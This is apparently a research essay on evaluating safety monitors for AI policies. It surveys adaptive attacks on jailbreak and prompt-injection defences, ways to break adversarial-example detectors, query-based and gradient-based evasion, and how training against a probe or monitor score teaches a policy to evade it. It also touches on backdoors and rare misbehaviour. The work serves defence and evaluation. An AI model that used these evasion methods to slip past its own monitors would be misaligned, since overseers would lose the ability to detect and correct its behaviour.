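Most current monitors read text, so the record of text defences is more relevant to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

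The researchers attacked the defences with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes, and a competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the methods most likely to work and gave them a large computing budget. They checked the successful attacks by hand instead of relying on an automated judge.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
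|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, for example, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were ten years earlier, because many papers only replay old attacks. Automated search also missed some weaknesses. It succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants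 collectively succeeded in all of them.

Filter models are the closest of these defences to monitors, since both are classifiers that read text and output a score. But the attacker received the filter's confidence score after every attempt during the search. A policy gets comparable feedback if its monitor's score enters the reward, whereas a deployed policy may never receive that score. The result is much stronger evidence about training against a monitor than about a policy that is monitored for the first time. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. A monitor with the same weakness could still catch most misbehaviour that hasn't been shaped by pressure to evade the monitor.

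### Why weak tests pass for strong ones

A tester can try only some of the attacks that a threat model allows. An input counts as robust in the test if none of those attacks changes the model's answer, but it is truly robust only if no permitted change does. Therefore

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

A bug, poor settings or an early stop in an attack can only make the defence look better than it is. Likewise, a monitor's worst-case miss rate is at least as high as the rate a tester measures. A low measured rate could mean that the monitor has no gaps or that the tester's search got stuck.

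Ordinary software bugs usually cause visible trouble, but a bug in an attack makes the defence look strong, which is the result its developers hoped for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore advises researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once it is finished. Tramèr and colleagues add that many researchers reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, and that it is possible to build a weak defence that stops any given attack.

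Random testing can't replace testing by an adversary. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

Their first rule is to state a threat model precisely enough that an experiment could disprove the claim, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They also ask authors to report accuracy on ordinary inputs and release their code and trained models. Several other rules are checks on the attack. The last column of this table adds a counterpart for monitors.

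| Check on an attack against an image classifier | Problem it can reveal | Counterpart for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A larger ε always raises the success rate | The search gets stuck | Giving the test adversary more freedom does not lower the miss rate |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early | Doubling the adversary's training adds hardly any misses |
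| Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't | The gradients are misleading | An adversary that sees the monitor's score beats one that doesn't |
| At very large ε, accuracy falls to chance | Something blocks the attack | With all evidence of harm removed, the monitor flags harmful and harmless cases equally often |
| The attack also breaks a defence known to be weak | A bug in the attack | The adversary gets past a deliberately weakened monitor |

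The check at very large ε would have exposed Sabre. A similar check works for tests of monitors. Suppose harmful and harmless runs look the same to a monitor because the harm depends on something missing from its input. If the monitor flags a share p of the harmless runs, it also flags a share p of the harmful ones. Its miss rate is then 1 − p and its false alarm rate is p, so the two add up to 100%. If testers measure a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate instead, the harmful test cases must differ from the harmless ones in some way the testers overlooked.

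Carlini and colleagues also recommend scoring a defence by the best attack on each image, not by its average accuracy against each attack. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image reduces accuracy to zero. A monitor's testers could similarly count a task as a failure for the monitor if any of their adversaries completed the harm undetected.

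Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as proof of a defence's quality. They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and note that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not pass them all.

Outsiders could find the errors in these defences because they could rerun the tests. The code for every defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied was public or available on request. Developers seldom give outsiders such access to a production monitor, so a mistake like the one in Sabre's evaluation could go unnoticed for longer.

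### Automating the attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because someone has to work out why existing attacks fail against each defence. AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their hand-made attacks broke the defence completely.

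Language models can now do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13% of the real defences, while Opus 4 broke 30%. Current models are much more capable than either, so 37% is best treated as a lower bound on what agents can do today.

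*Auto-ART* (2026) automates a narrower part of the job. The framework first checks for signs, such as a large gap between white-box and black-box results, that an attack is failing for technical reasons. It then attacks the model under several measures of how much the input has changed, because a model that resists one kind of change may fail against another. Its developers tried it on ten RobustBench models.

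If attacks took less effort to run, developers could retest a monitor after every update instead of relying on an old result. But automated testers can all miss the same attacks, and in Nasr and colleagues' experiments people still found attacks that the automated search had missed.

### Does a test adversary resemble a real policy?

Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from about 0.5% to 23%, depending on how the testers produced the test cases (*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, 2026).

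One could reply that the high figures describe the testers' adversaries, not any policy that a company would deploy. This is largely right if the monitor misses misbehaviour only by chance, because a search for rare gaps overstates how often ordinary misbehaviour will fall into them. Real incidents would give a better estimate, but developers may have few serious ones to sample from.

The reply is much weaker if the monitor's score influences training, because training then searches for gaps in the monitor too. A low miss rate against an adversary that barely searched is no evidence that a long training run would find no gaps. The testers would need to search at least as hard as the training does, with at least as much feedback from the monitor.

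A difference between the adversary and the policy can also make a test too easy. Griffin and colleagues warn that test cases can contain traces of how the testers made them, which affect the monitor's judgements. If real misbehaviour lacks those traces, even the highest measured miss rate could underestimate the real one. Griffin and colleagues conclude that testers need a separate argument that their test cases are informative about deployment, and they consider making that argument convincing an open problem.

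Researchers who study image classifiers had a similar dispute about small changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ε rule doesn't match most real threats but argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. This is plausible if realistic attackers can do everything the ε attacker can and more. A policy has more freedom than the ε attacker in what it does, but it may have far fewer attempts and no access to the monitor's score. A monitor that fails against a well-informed adversary may therefore still catch a policy that lacks that information.

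Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting an attack's success rate against ε instead of reporting it at a single value. Developers could similarly plot a monitor's miss rate against the adversary's effort, measured by its training compute, its number of attempts and how much of the monitor's output it sees. The low-effort end would be most relevant to a policy that has never received feedback from the monitor, and the high-effort end to one that has trained against it. If the miss rate is still rising at the highest effort tested, the testers haven't yet found the worst case.

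## Whether detecting an attack is easier than resisting it

A monitor only has to detect misbehaviour, not do the policy's job or undo its mistakes, and detecting misbehaviour sounds easier than preventing it. Image researchers once had a similar hope. Their classifiers kept mislabelling adversarial examples, so several groups tried to detect those examples and refuse to label them. This is the adversarial-example research closest to monitoring, although the detectors checked for signs of tampering rather than for harm, as a monitor does.

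### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to tell altered images from natural ones. Three relied on principal component analysis, which describes each image by the main ways images in a dataset vary. Two applied other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the classifier.

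| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported |
| Limited | How the detector works and how its developers trained it, but not its weights | Attacks built on a surrogate got past detectors that had stopped the zero-knowledge attacker, in some cases 98% of the time |
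| Perfect | Everything, including the detector's weights | All ten failed |

One of the ten detectors resembles a probe, because it reads the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of these attack images and falsely flagged 28% of natural ones. An attack designed to evade the detector defeated it completely. This attack had to change the images 34% more than was needed to fool an undefended classifier, but the changes were still invisible.

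Another detector worked on handwritten digits because the border pixels of those images are nearly always black, and the attacks happened to brighten them slightly. Photographs have no such border, so the same method found no difference between natural and altered ones. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could leave the digits' borders alone. Griffin and colleagues warn about similar traces in test cases for monitors.

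To beat a classifier and its detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an additional class, "adversarial". Let Zᵢ(x) be the classifier's score for class i, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects x. The additional class gets the score

(1 + D(x)) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x).

As long as the top ordinary score is positive, the merged classifier's added score exceeds it exactly when the detector rejects the image. A standard attack can then search for an image that the merged classifier gives a chosen wrong label. Against one of the neural-network detectors, this attack succeeded every time, and the average change to a digit grew only from 2.05 to 2.31.

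The detector that randomly switches off parts of the network still caught 60% of the attacks made with the merged classifier, because its score varied over too wide a range for the search to follow. Carlini and Wagner then changed the search to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. They considered this the only detector they hadn't completely broken, because the changes to photographs had to be about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them.

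The detectors built from a second neural network did worst. Most monitors are also neural networks, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because those detectors had learned only what particular attacks do to an image, while a language-model monitor can use what it learned about harm in training.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that robust detection and robust classification are equally hard, apart from a factor of two in the size of the changes and the computing time needed. Let f be a classifier that always returns a label. Let g be a detector, meaning a classifier that can also reject an input, written ⊥. For a random input x with the correct label y and a distance d, the robust risk of the classifier is

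R(f, ε) = the probability that some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y.

The robust risk with rejection is

R⊥(g, ε) = the probability that g(x) ≠ y, or that some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has g(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}.

The detector makes an error if it rejects an original input, but not if it rejects an altered one. Without that rule, a detector that rejected every input would make no errors.

Suppose a detector g has R⊥(g, ε) = β. Then there is a classifier f with R(f, ε/2) ≤ β, and f makes no more errors than g on unaltered inputs. Given an input x̂, it works like this:

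1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an x on which g is robust. That is, g labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of x. An attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If g accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may return a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality

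d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so g's label for x′ is right as well. The classifier can therefore fail only where the detector wasn't robust. Nobody could run it on real images, because the search in step 2 is far too slow, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

Coding theory has a standard result of the same form. If a sender repeats each bit three times, 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. When noise flips one or two bits, the receiver sees a mixture such as 011 and knows that an error occurred. Three flips go undetected because they turn 000 into 111. To correct an error, the receiver picks the nearest valid word, so 010 becomes 000. This fails when two flips turn 000 into 011, which is nearer to 111. The code therefore detects up to two errors but corrects only one. A receiver who rejects mixtures is like Tramèr's detector with ε = 2, and one who picks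 the valid word within one flip is like the classifier with ε/2 = 1.

The converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector. Given an input x̂, the detector returns a label only if the classifier gives that label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, and otherwise rejects the input. If an attacker produced x̂ by moving x by up to ε, the point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector either returns the right label or rejects.

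This direction lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered inputs that lie close to a different label. For the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, accuracy would fall from 93.68% to at most 73.71%. The detector would reject about a fifth of all unaltered images even though the classifier labels them correctly, which is too many false alarms for a monitor to be useful.

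Tramèr states that, for any metric, a detector robust to a given distance implies a classifier robust to half that distance, and the converse. But the converse also requires a point halfway between the two inputs. Such a point exists for distances between images, but may not when distance is a count of flipped bits or edited words. For example, in the three-bit code that writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, taking the majority is correct for every word within 1.5 flips, which means at most one flip. Yet no detector can catch three flips, because they turn one valid codeword into the other.

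### A plausibility check for detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published results were believable. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 per pixel, the theorem implies that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% against changes of 4/255. Claiming 90% for the detector therefore amounts to claiming a breakthrough in robust classification, even if its developers present detection as an easier problem.

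The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied that classifiers could be far more robust than the best then known. One paper reported at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of length 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% against changes half as long. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

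One paper did use adaptive attacks, but its figures were implausible. It reported a miss rate of at most 5% and a false alarm rate of at most 20% on images of handwritten digits, for changes to the images of length up to 8.9. That is much longer than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

Tramèr argues that a classifier too slow to run could still be a breakthrough, because it is slow only when labeling an input, and data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images, so the remaining problem is how well the model handles new ones. But Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computing would help. The check therefore gives reason to suspect a detector but doesn't prove that it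 fails. Detectors with certificates, whose robustness figures can't be overestimates, fit the factor of two to within about two percentage points.

### Which premises hold for a monitor

The proof of Tramèr's reduction needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. If testers change up to k words of a known harmful transcript, the number of edits is such a distance. A policy that can do the harm in any way has no starting transcript and no limit on distance. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) lets the attacker submit any input and notes that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply in that setting.

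The proof also requires an unaltered input that the detector accepts, which guarantees that the search in step 2 succeeds. But harmful behaviour may not be an altered version of anything harmless. In that case, a good monitor flags the behaviour and all its variants, so the search finds nothing and the classifier has no basis for its label.

Finally, the detector and the classifier must use the same labels, with rejection as an additional answer. A basic monitor has only two answers, harmless and harmful, and "harmful" is its alarm. In that sense it is already a classifier, and detecting harm is the same task as classifying it.

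A version of the theorem still holds despite these last two differences, provided a distance between behaviours is defined. Suppose a monitor flags everything within ε of a harmful behaviour and passes ordinary harmless behaviour. We can derive a second monitor that passes a behaviour if the first monitor passes anything within ε/2 of it. If somebody alters an ordinary harmless behaviour by up to ε/2, the second monitor still passes it, because the first monitor passes the unaltered behaviour, which is within ε/2. If somebody alters a harmful behaviour by up to ε/2, everything within ε/2 of the result is within ε of the original harmful behaviour. The first monitor flags all of it, so the second monitor flags the altered behaviour. The second monitor therefore resists both evasion and attempts to cause false alarms, for alterations of up to ε/2.

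So a developer who reports that a monitor withstands large rewordings of harmful transcripts is implicitly claiming to have a very robust text classifier, and Tramèr's check applies. If the policy can choose any harmful behaviour, the theorem gives no reason for optimism or pessimism. The monitor then has to be right about everything harmful the policy might do, and attacking that particular monitor is the only way to find out how close it comes.

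Monitors that can refer doubtful cases to a person fit Tramèr's definitions better, but those definitions include no penalty for referring altered inputs, even though each referral takes a reviewer's time. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty for each rejection that depends on how far the input has been altered. Tramèr's theorem also leaves out the reviewer's decisions. If reviewers usually reach the right answer, referral helps even when it doesn't make the monitor itself much more robust.

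### Where detection does have an advantage

Other theoretical work gives detection a larger advantage by using a different threat model. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes one in which classifiers that may abstain are provably robust and classifiers that must answer are not. Lowering the abstaining classifiers' risk of a wrong answer also makes them abstain more often on natural inputs, so a monitor of this kind would make more referrals.

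Seeing the inputs before finalising the model also helps. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues combined this with letting the model reject inputs in *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023). They reported 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.6% for the best conventional defence they cite. A developer could do something similar by reviewing a day's logs together and adjusting the monitor to them. But their proof holds only for small changes to the input, and a review after the fact comes too late to prevent the harm.

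Extra computation after the input arrives can have a similar effect. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task on which every fixed model with a given training budget fails, but a defence with the same budget succeeds by continuing to compute after it sees the attack. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, and the task is artificial. Still, the result gives some theoretical support to monitors that investigate a suspicious case instead of scoring it once.

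*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem closer to that of a policy that behaves well except on rare occasions. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. In the paper's game, the attacker picks a model, a trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then changes how the model behaves on that trigger and on at most a small share of other inputs. The defender sees either the original model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and has to say which.

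With unlimited computing power, detection is possible under almost the same conditions as learning the model's behaviour from examples. With limited computing power, detection can be strictly easier than learning. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a natural example, because the defender needs no more time than it takes to run one tree. But for the much broader class of all reasonably small circuits, no efficient method can detect the backdoor, given standard cryptographic assumptions. All of these defences also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker can choose it, as a policy that picks its own moment to misbehave can, planting an undetectable backdoor is too easy for them to work.

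### Activation monitors at a matched false alarm rate

Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1%. Research on activation monitors often reports AUC instead, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A high AUC can hide failures at the false alarm rates that matter. Suppose every harmful case outscores 90% of harmless cases but none of the remaining 10%. The AUC is 0.9, but at a 1% false alarm rate the monitor catches nothing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

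Even measured by AUC, probes sometimes gain little over a classifier that uses only which words a text contains. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes beat the word-based classifier by only 0.01 to 0.08 at detecting answers that flatter the user's views. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the word-based classifier reached 0.90 on toxic text, against 0.93 to 0.95 for methods that read activations. The gap was larger for sentiment (0.83 against 0.97), where a classifier that ignores word order can misclassify phrases like "not bad".

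Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 open models on 2,248 reworded requests, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful. To compare each monitor with the model at the same false alarm rate, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. Every monitor had been close to perfect before the rewording.

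| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | Text | 23.9% |
| Latent Guard, an earlier activation monitor | Activations at the end of the request | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusal | None | 32.1% |
| Small neural network | A numerical summary of the text | 34.9% |
| Small neural network | Activations at the end of the request | 36.0% |
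| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | Text | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 43.9% |

Mishra and colleagues found that the version in the last row, which looks like a clear success for activations, mostly tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Within a single model, its typical gain over refusal was only 7.4 percentage points, and part of that came from refusals that their automated check had counted as answers. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful requests that the check had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

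A monitor that reads the model's decision is a poor check on users' requests, because it tends to miss harmful requests that the model is willing to answer. The decision may be the right thing to read when monitoring for a policy's own misbehaviour. But the study measured refusal of harmful requests, which is weak evidence of whether a probe could recognise a decision to misbehave. It also left out more elaborate probes and set each model's threshold using only about 24 flagged harmless requests.

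Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested some of those more elaborate designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a monitor. The false alarm rates differ slightly because the researchers chose the thresholds on separate data to minimise a weighted sum of errors.

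| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary requests | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long inputs | Missed attacks that a model had rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Their selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole input, so a short harmful passage in a long input barely raises the score. The selected probe averages over ten tokens (short pieces of text) at a time and keeps the highest average. Running it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. Letting the probe decide clear cases and sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. But the selected probe missed about twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini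 2.5 Flash did, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

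## What gradients reveal, and when a policy has them

An adaptive attack on a classifier can take one calculation or millions of attempts, depending mostly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with the classifier's weights can compute its gradient, a list of numbers for how fast the score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A policy doesn't normally have its monitor's weights, but some ways of training a policy use the monitor's gradient or an estimate of it. The policy can then learn to evade the monitor without carrying out an attack itself.

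### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* explains the power of gradients with a linear classifier, whose score for an input x is w·x, the sum of the input values multiplied by their weights. Adding a change η moves the score by w·η. If no entry of η may be larger than ε, the best choice is

η = ε sign(w),

which adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Every entry then pushes the score in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by εmn.

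If a score depends on 1,000 weights of size 0.1, and each input changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, each input contributes 0.001 and the score rises by 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. With n inputs, the aligned change is √n times as effective as the random one, or about 500 times for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise does little damage.

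For a neural network, the attacker replaces w with the gradient of the network's loss J at the image x:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes a single gradient calculation. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered images and a small neural network misclassify 89.4%. Training the network on digits with random changes of the same size hardly helped, and it still misclassified 86.2% under attack.

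The paper concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, typically more than a path in a random direction, whereas the linear explanation predicts that it should cross few. So the explanation is incomplete for deep networks. But the attack only requires the gradient to predict roughly which way the score will move, and an attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

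For a linear probe the explanation is exact, because the probe's weights are its gradient with respect to the activations, whatever the input.

### From full access to none

An attacker without the weights may see the classifier's scores, only its final decisions, or neither. With scores, even a crude search works well. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changed random square patches of an image and kept each change that brought the score closer to an error. It was tested against three networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Successful attacks needed an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network, and the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images.

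Forcing a particular wrong label takes many more queries than causing any wrong label. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how the number of queries rises as the classifier returns less information.

| What the attacker sees | Attack | Goal | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fast gradient sign method | Any wrong label | One gradient calculation |
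| Scores for all classes | Andriushchenko and colleagues | Any wrong label | 31 to 197 (average) |
| Scores for all classes | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label | 11,550 (median) |
| The top label and its score | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label | 49,624 (median) |
| The top label only | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label | 2.7 million (median) |
| Nothing | Attack on a surrogate | Either | None |

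The number of queries an attack needs depends on its method as well as on the attacker's access to the model. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) reports that an early score-based attack needed about 2.1 million queries to force a chosen label, while the paper's own attack needed about 16,000.

An attacker who sees only decisions has an additional problem, because the decision stays the same until the input crosses the boundary between two labels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, dealt with this by working at the boundary itself. Their attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then tries many tiny random steps u₁, …, u_B from that point. Let φ be +1 if a step leaves the label wrong and −1 if it makes it right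 again. The average

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ

points approximately along the gradient, so an attacker can recover its direction from yes-or-no answers alone. Against a 50-layer ImageNet network, 1,000 queries were enough to fool it on about half of the images with changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who had the scores, needed an average of 73 queries against the same type of network for slightly smaller changes. Matching the very small changes of white-box attacks took Chen and colleagues 10,000 to 15,000 queries.

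*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) still describes the number of queries as a major obstacle for attacks that see only the model's decisions. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and found that the most efficient ones, whether or not they could see the model's scores, also used gradients from a surrogate model.

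A monitor's alarm is a decision of this kind. With a threshold of 0.8, behaviour scoring 0.99 and behaviour scoring 0.81 set off the same alarm, so an evader who sees only alarms can't tell that the second nearly escaped detection. The query counts themselves don't apply to monitors, because a monitor has two possible answers instead of 1,000 and its input is seldom an image.

### Hiding the gradient

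Because gradients make attacks so easy, a defender might try to make them useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that were accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied, often unintentionally, on obfuscated gradients, which an attacker can't easily follow. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They distinguished three types of obfuscated gradient.

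| Type | Cause | How the attack gets around it | Example: accuracy under the original and the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative, or unstable arithmetic | Run the real step, but compute the gradient as if it were a similar smooth one | Pixel values recoded as strings of ones and zeros: 50%, then 0% |
| Stochastic | Random choices made while the model runs | Average the gradient over many random choices | Random resizing and padding: 32.8%, then 0% |
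| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of computations that shrinks the gradient to nothing or makes it enormous | Replace the chain with a simpler approximation, or search only among inputs that it leaves unchanged | Cleaning each image with a generative model: 46%, then 9% |

The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness reported for either. Another defence combined adversarial training with the recoding in the first row. Its reported accuracy under attack was 80%, but the new attack cut that to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The defence hadn't learned to resist strong attacks because its developers had trained it against a weak one.

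As with defensive distillation, hiding the gradient leaves the weakness in place, because an attacker can find the same errors without it. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this on a network for handwritten digits whose gradients were known to be misleading. A standard white-box attack, restarted 100 times, left the network with 36.0% accuracy, while their attack, which used only the network's output scores, left it with 2.4%.

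Many monitors obscure their gradients without being designed to. A language model that writes out its verdict samples its words randomly, a threshold turns a score into a yes or no, and a chain of several monitors may have no usable gradient. These features don't protect a monitor against a search that uses only its answers, though they may increase the number of answers the search needs.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has not become more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That standard is reasonable for attackers who can repeat an attack at will, but too strict for an evader who gets only a handful of attempts. Increasing the number of queries needed from a hundred to a thousand could then determine whether the evader succeeds.

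### How information about the monitor reaches the policy

How much of this applies to a policy depends on what its developers do with the monitor's output.

| Use of the monitor | What the policy's training receives | Closest attack |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's score is part of the loss | The exact gradient at every step | White-box |
| The monitor's score is part of the reward | One score for each sampled behaviour | Score-based |
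| Only the alarm is part of the reward | One yes or no for each sampled behaviour | Decision-only |
| The monitor decides which training runs to keep | A few yes-or-no answers per run | None; more like overfitting to a test set |
| The monitor only watches the deployed policy | Nothing | Attacks without queries |

Take the probe first. Let h be the activations that the probe reads, s(h) its score and θ the policy's weights. If developers add λs(h) to the loss, where λ sets how much the score counts, the chain rule gives the extra term in the gradient as

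λ (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₕs.

For a linear probe with weights w, ∇ₕs is w. Each update therefore changes the policy's weights to push its activations in the direction that lowers the probe's score fastest. This is the white-box attack from the linear example, applied to activations instead of pixels. A change to the policy's weights also carries over to every later task, whereas an image attacker has to start again with each image.

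Nothing limits the activations to a distance ε from where they began. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that when researchers trained networks to withstand small disturbances to their hidden layers, some networks made their activations very large, so that a disturbance of fixed size no longer mattered.

The probe's score can fall because the policy misbehaves less, as the developers want, or because the policy's activations no longer represent misbehaviour in a way the probe can detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the second outcome for a probe that stayed fixed during training.

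An ordinary training run follows whatever gradient it has. It cannot work out why a gradient is useless and design a substitute, as Athalye and colleagues could. A probe with an obfuscated gradient might therefore resist training better than it resists a researcher, but this would not help a simple linear probe, whose gradient is not obfuscated.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Monitors that read text don't pass a gradient back to the policy in this way, because the policy produces its text by choosing one token after another, and choices have no derivative. Reinforcement learning only needs the scores. Let π(b) be the probability that a policy with weights θ produces the behaviour b, and let R(b) be the reward, such as the task performance J(b) minus some multiple of the monitor's score m(b). The gradient of the average reward is then

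∇E[R(b)] = Σ R(b) ∇π(b) = Σ R(b) π(b) ∇log π(b) = E[R(b) ∇log π(b)].

The middle step uses the fact that ∇log π = ∇π/π. The result is the score-function estimator, which contains no derivative of R. So training can sample some behaviours, have the monitor score them and adjust the probability of each according to its reward. This works for any monitor that returns a number, however complicated its internals.

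Ilyas and colleagues used the same identity to attack image classifiers. They sampled random variations of an image, weighted each one by the classifier's score and averaged them to estimate the gradient. Reinforcement learning against a monitor is thus a score-based attack in which the policy generates the variations.

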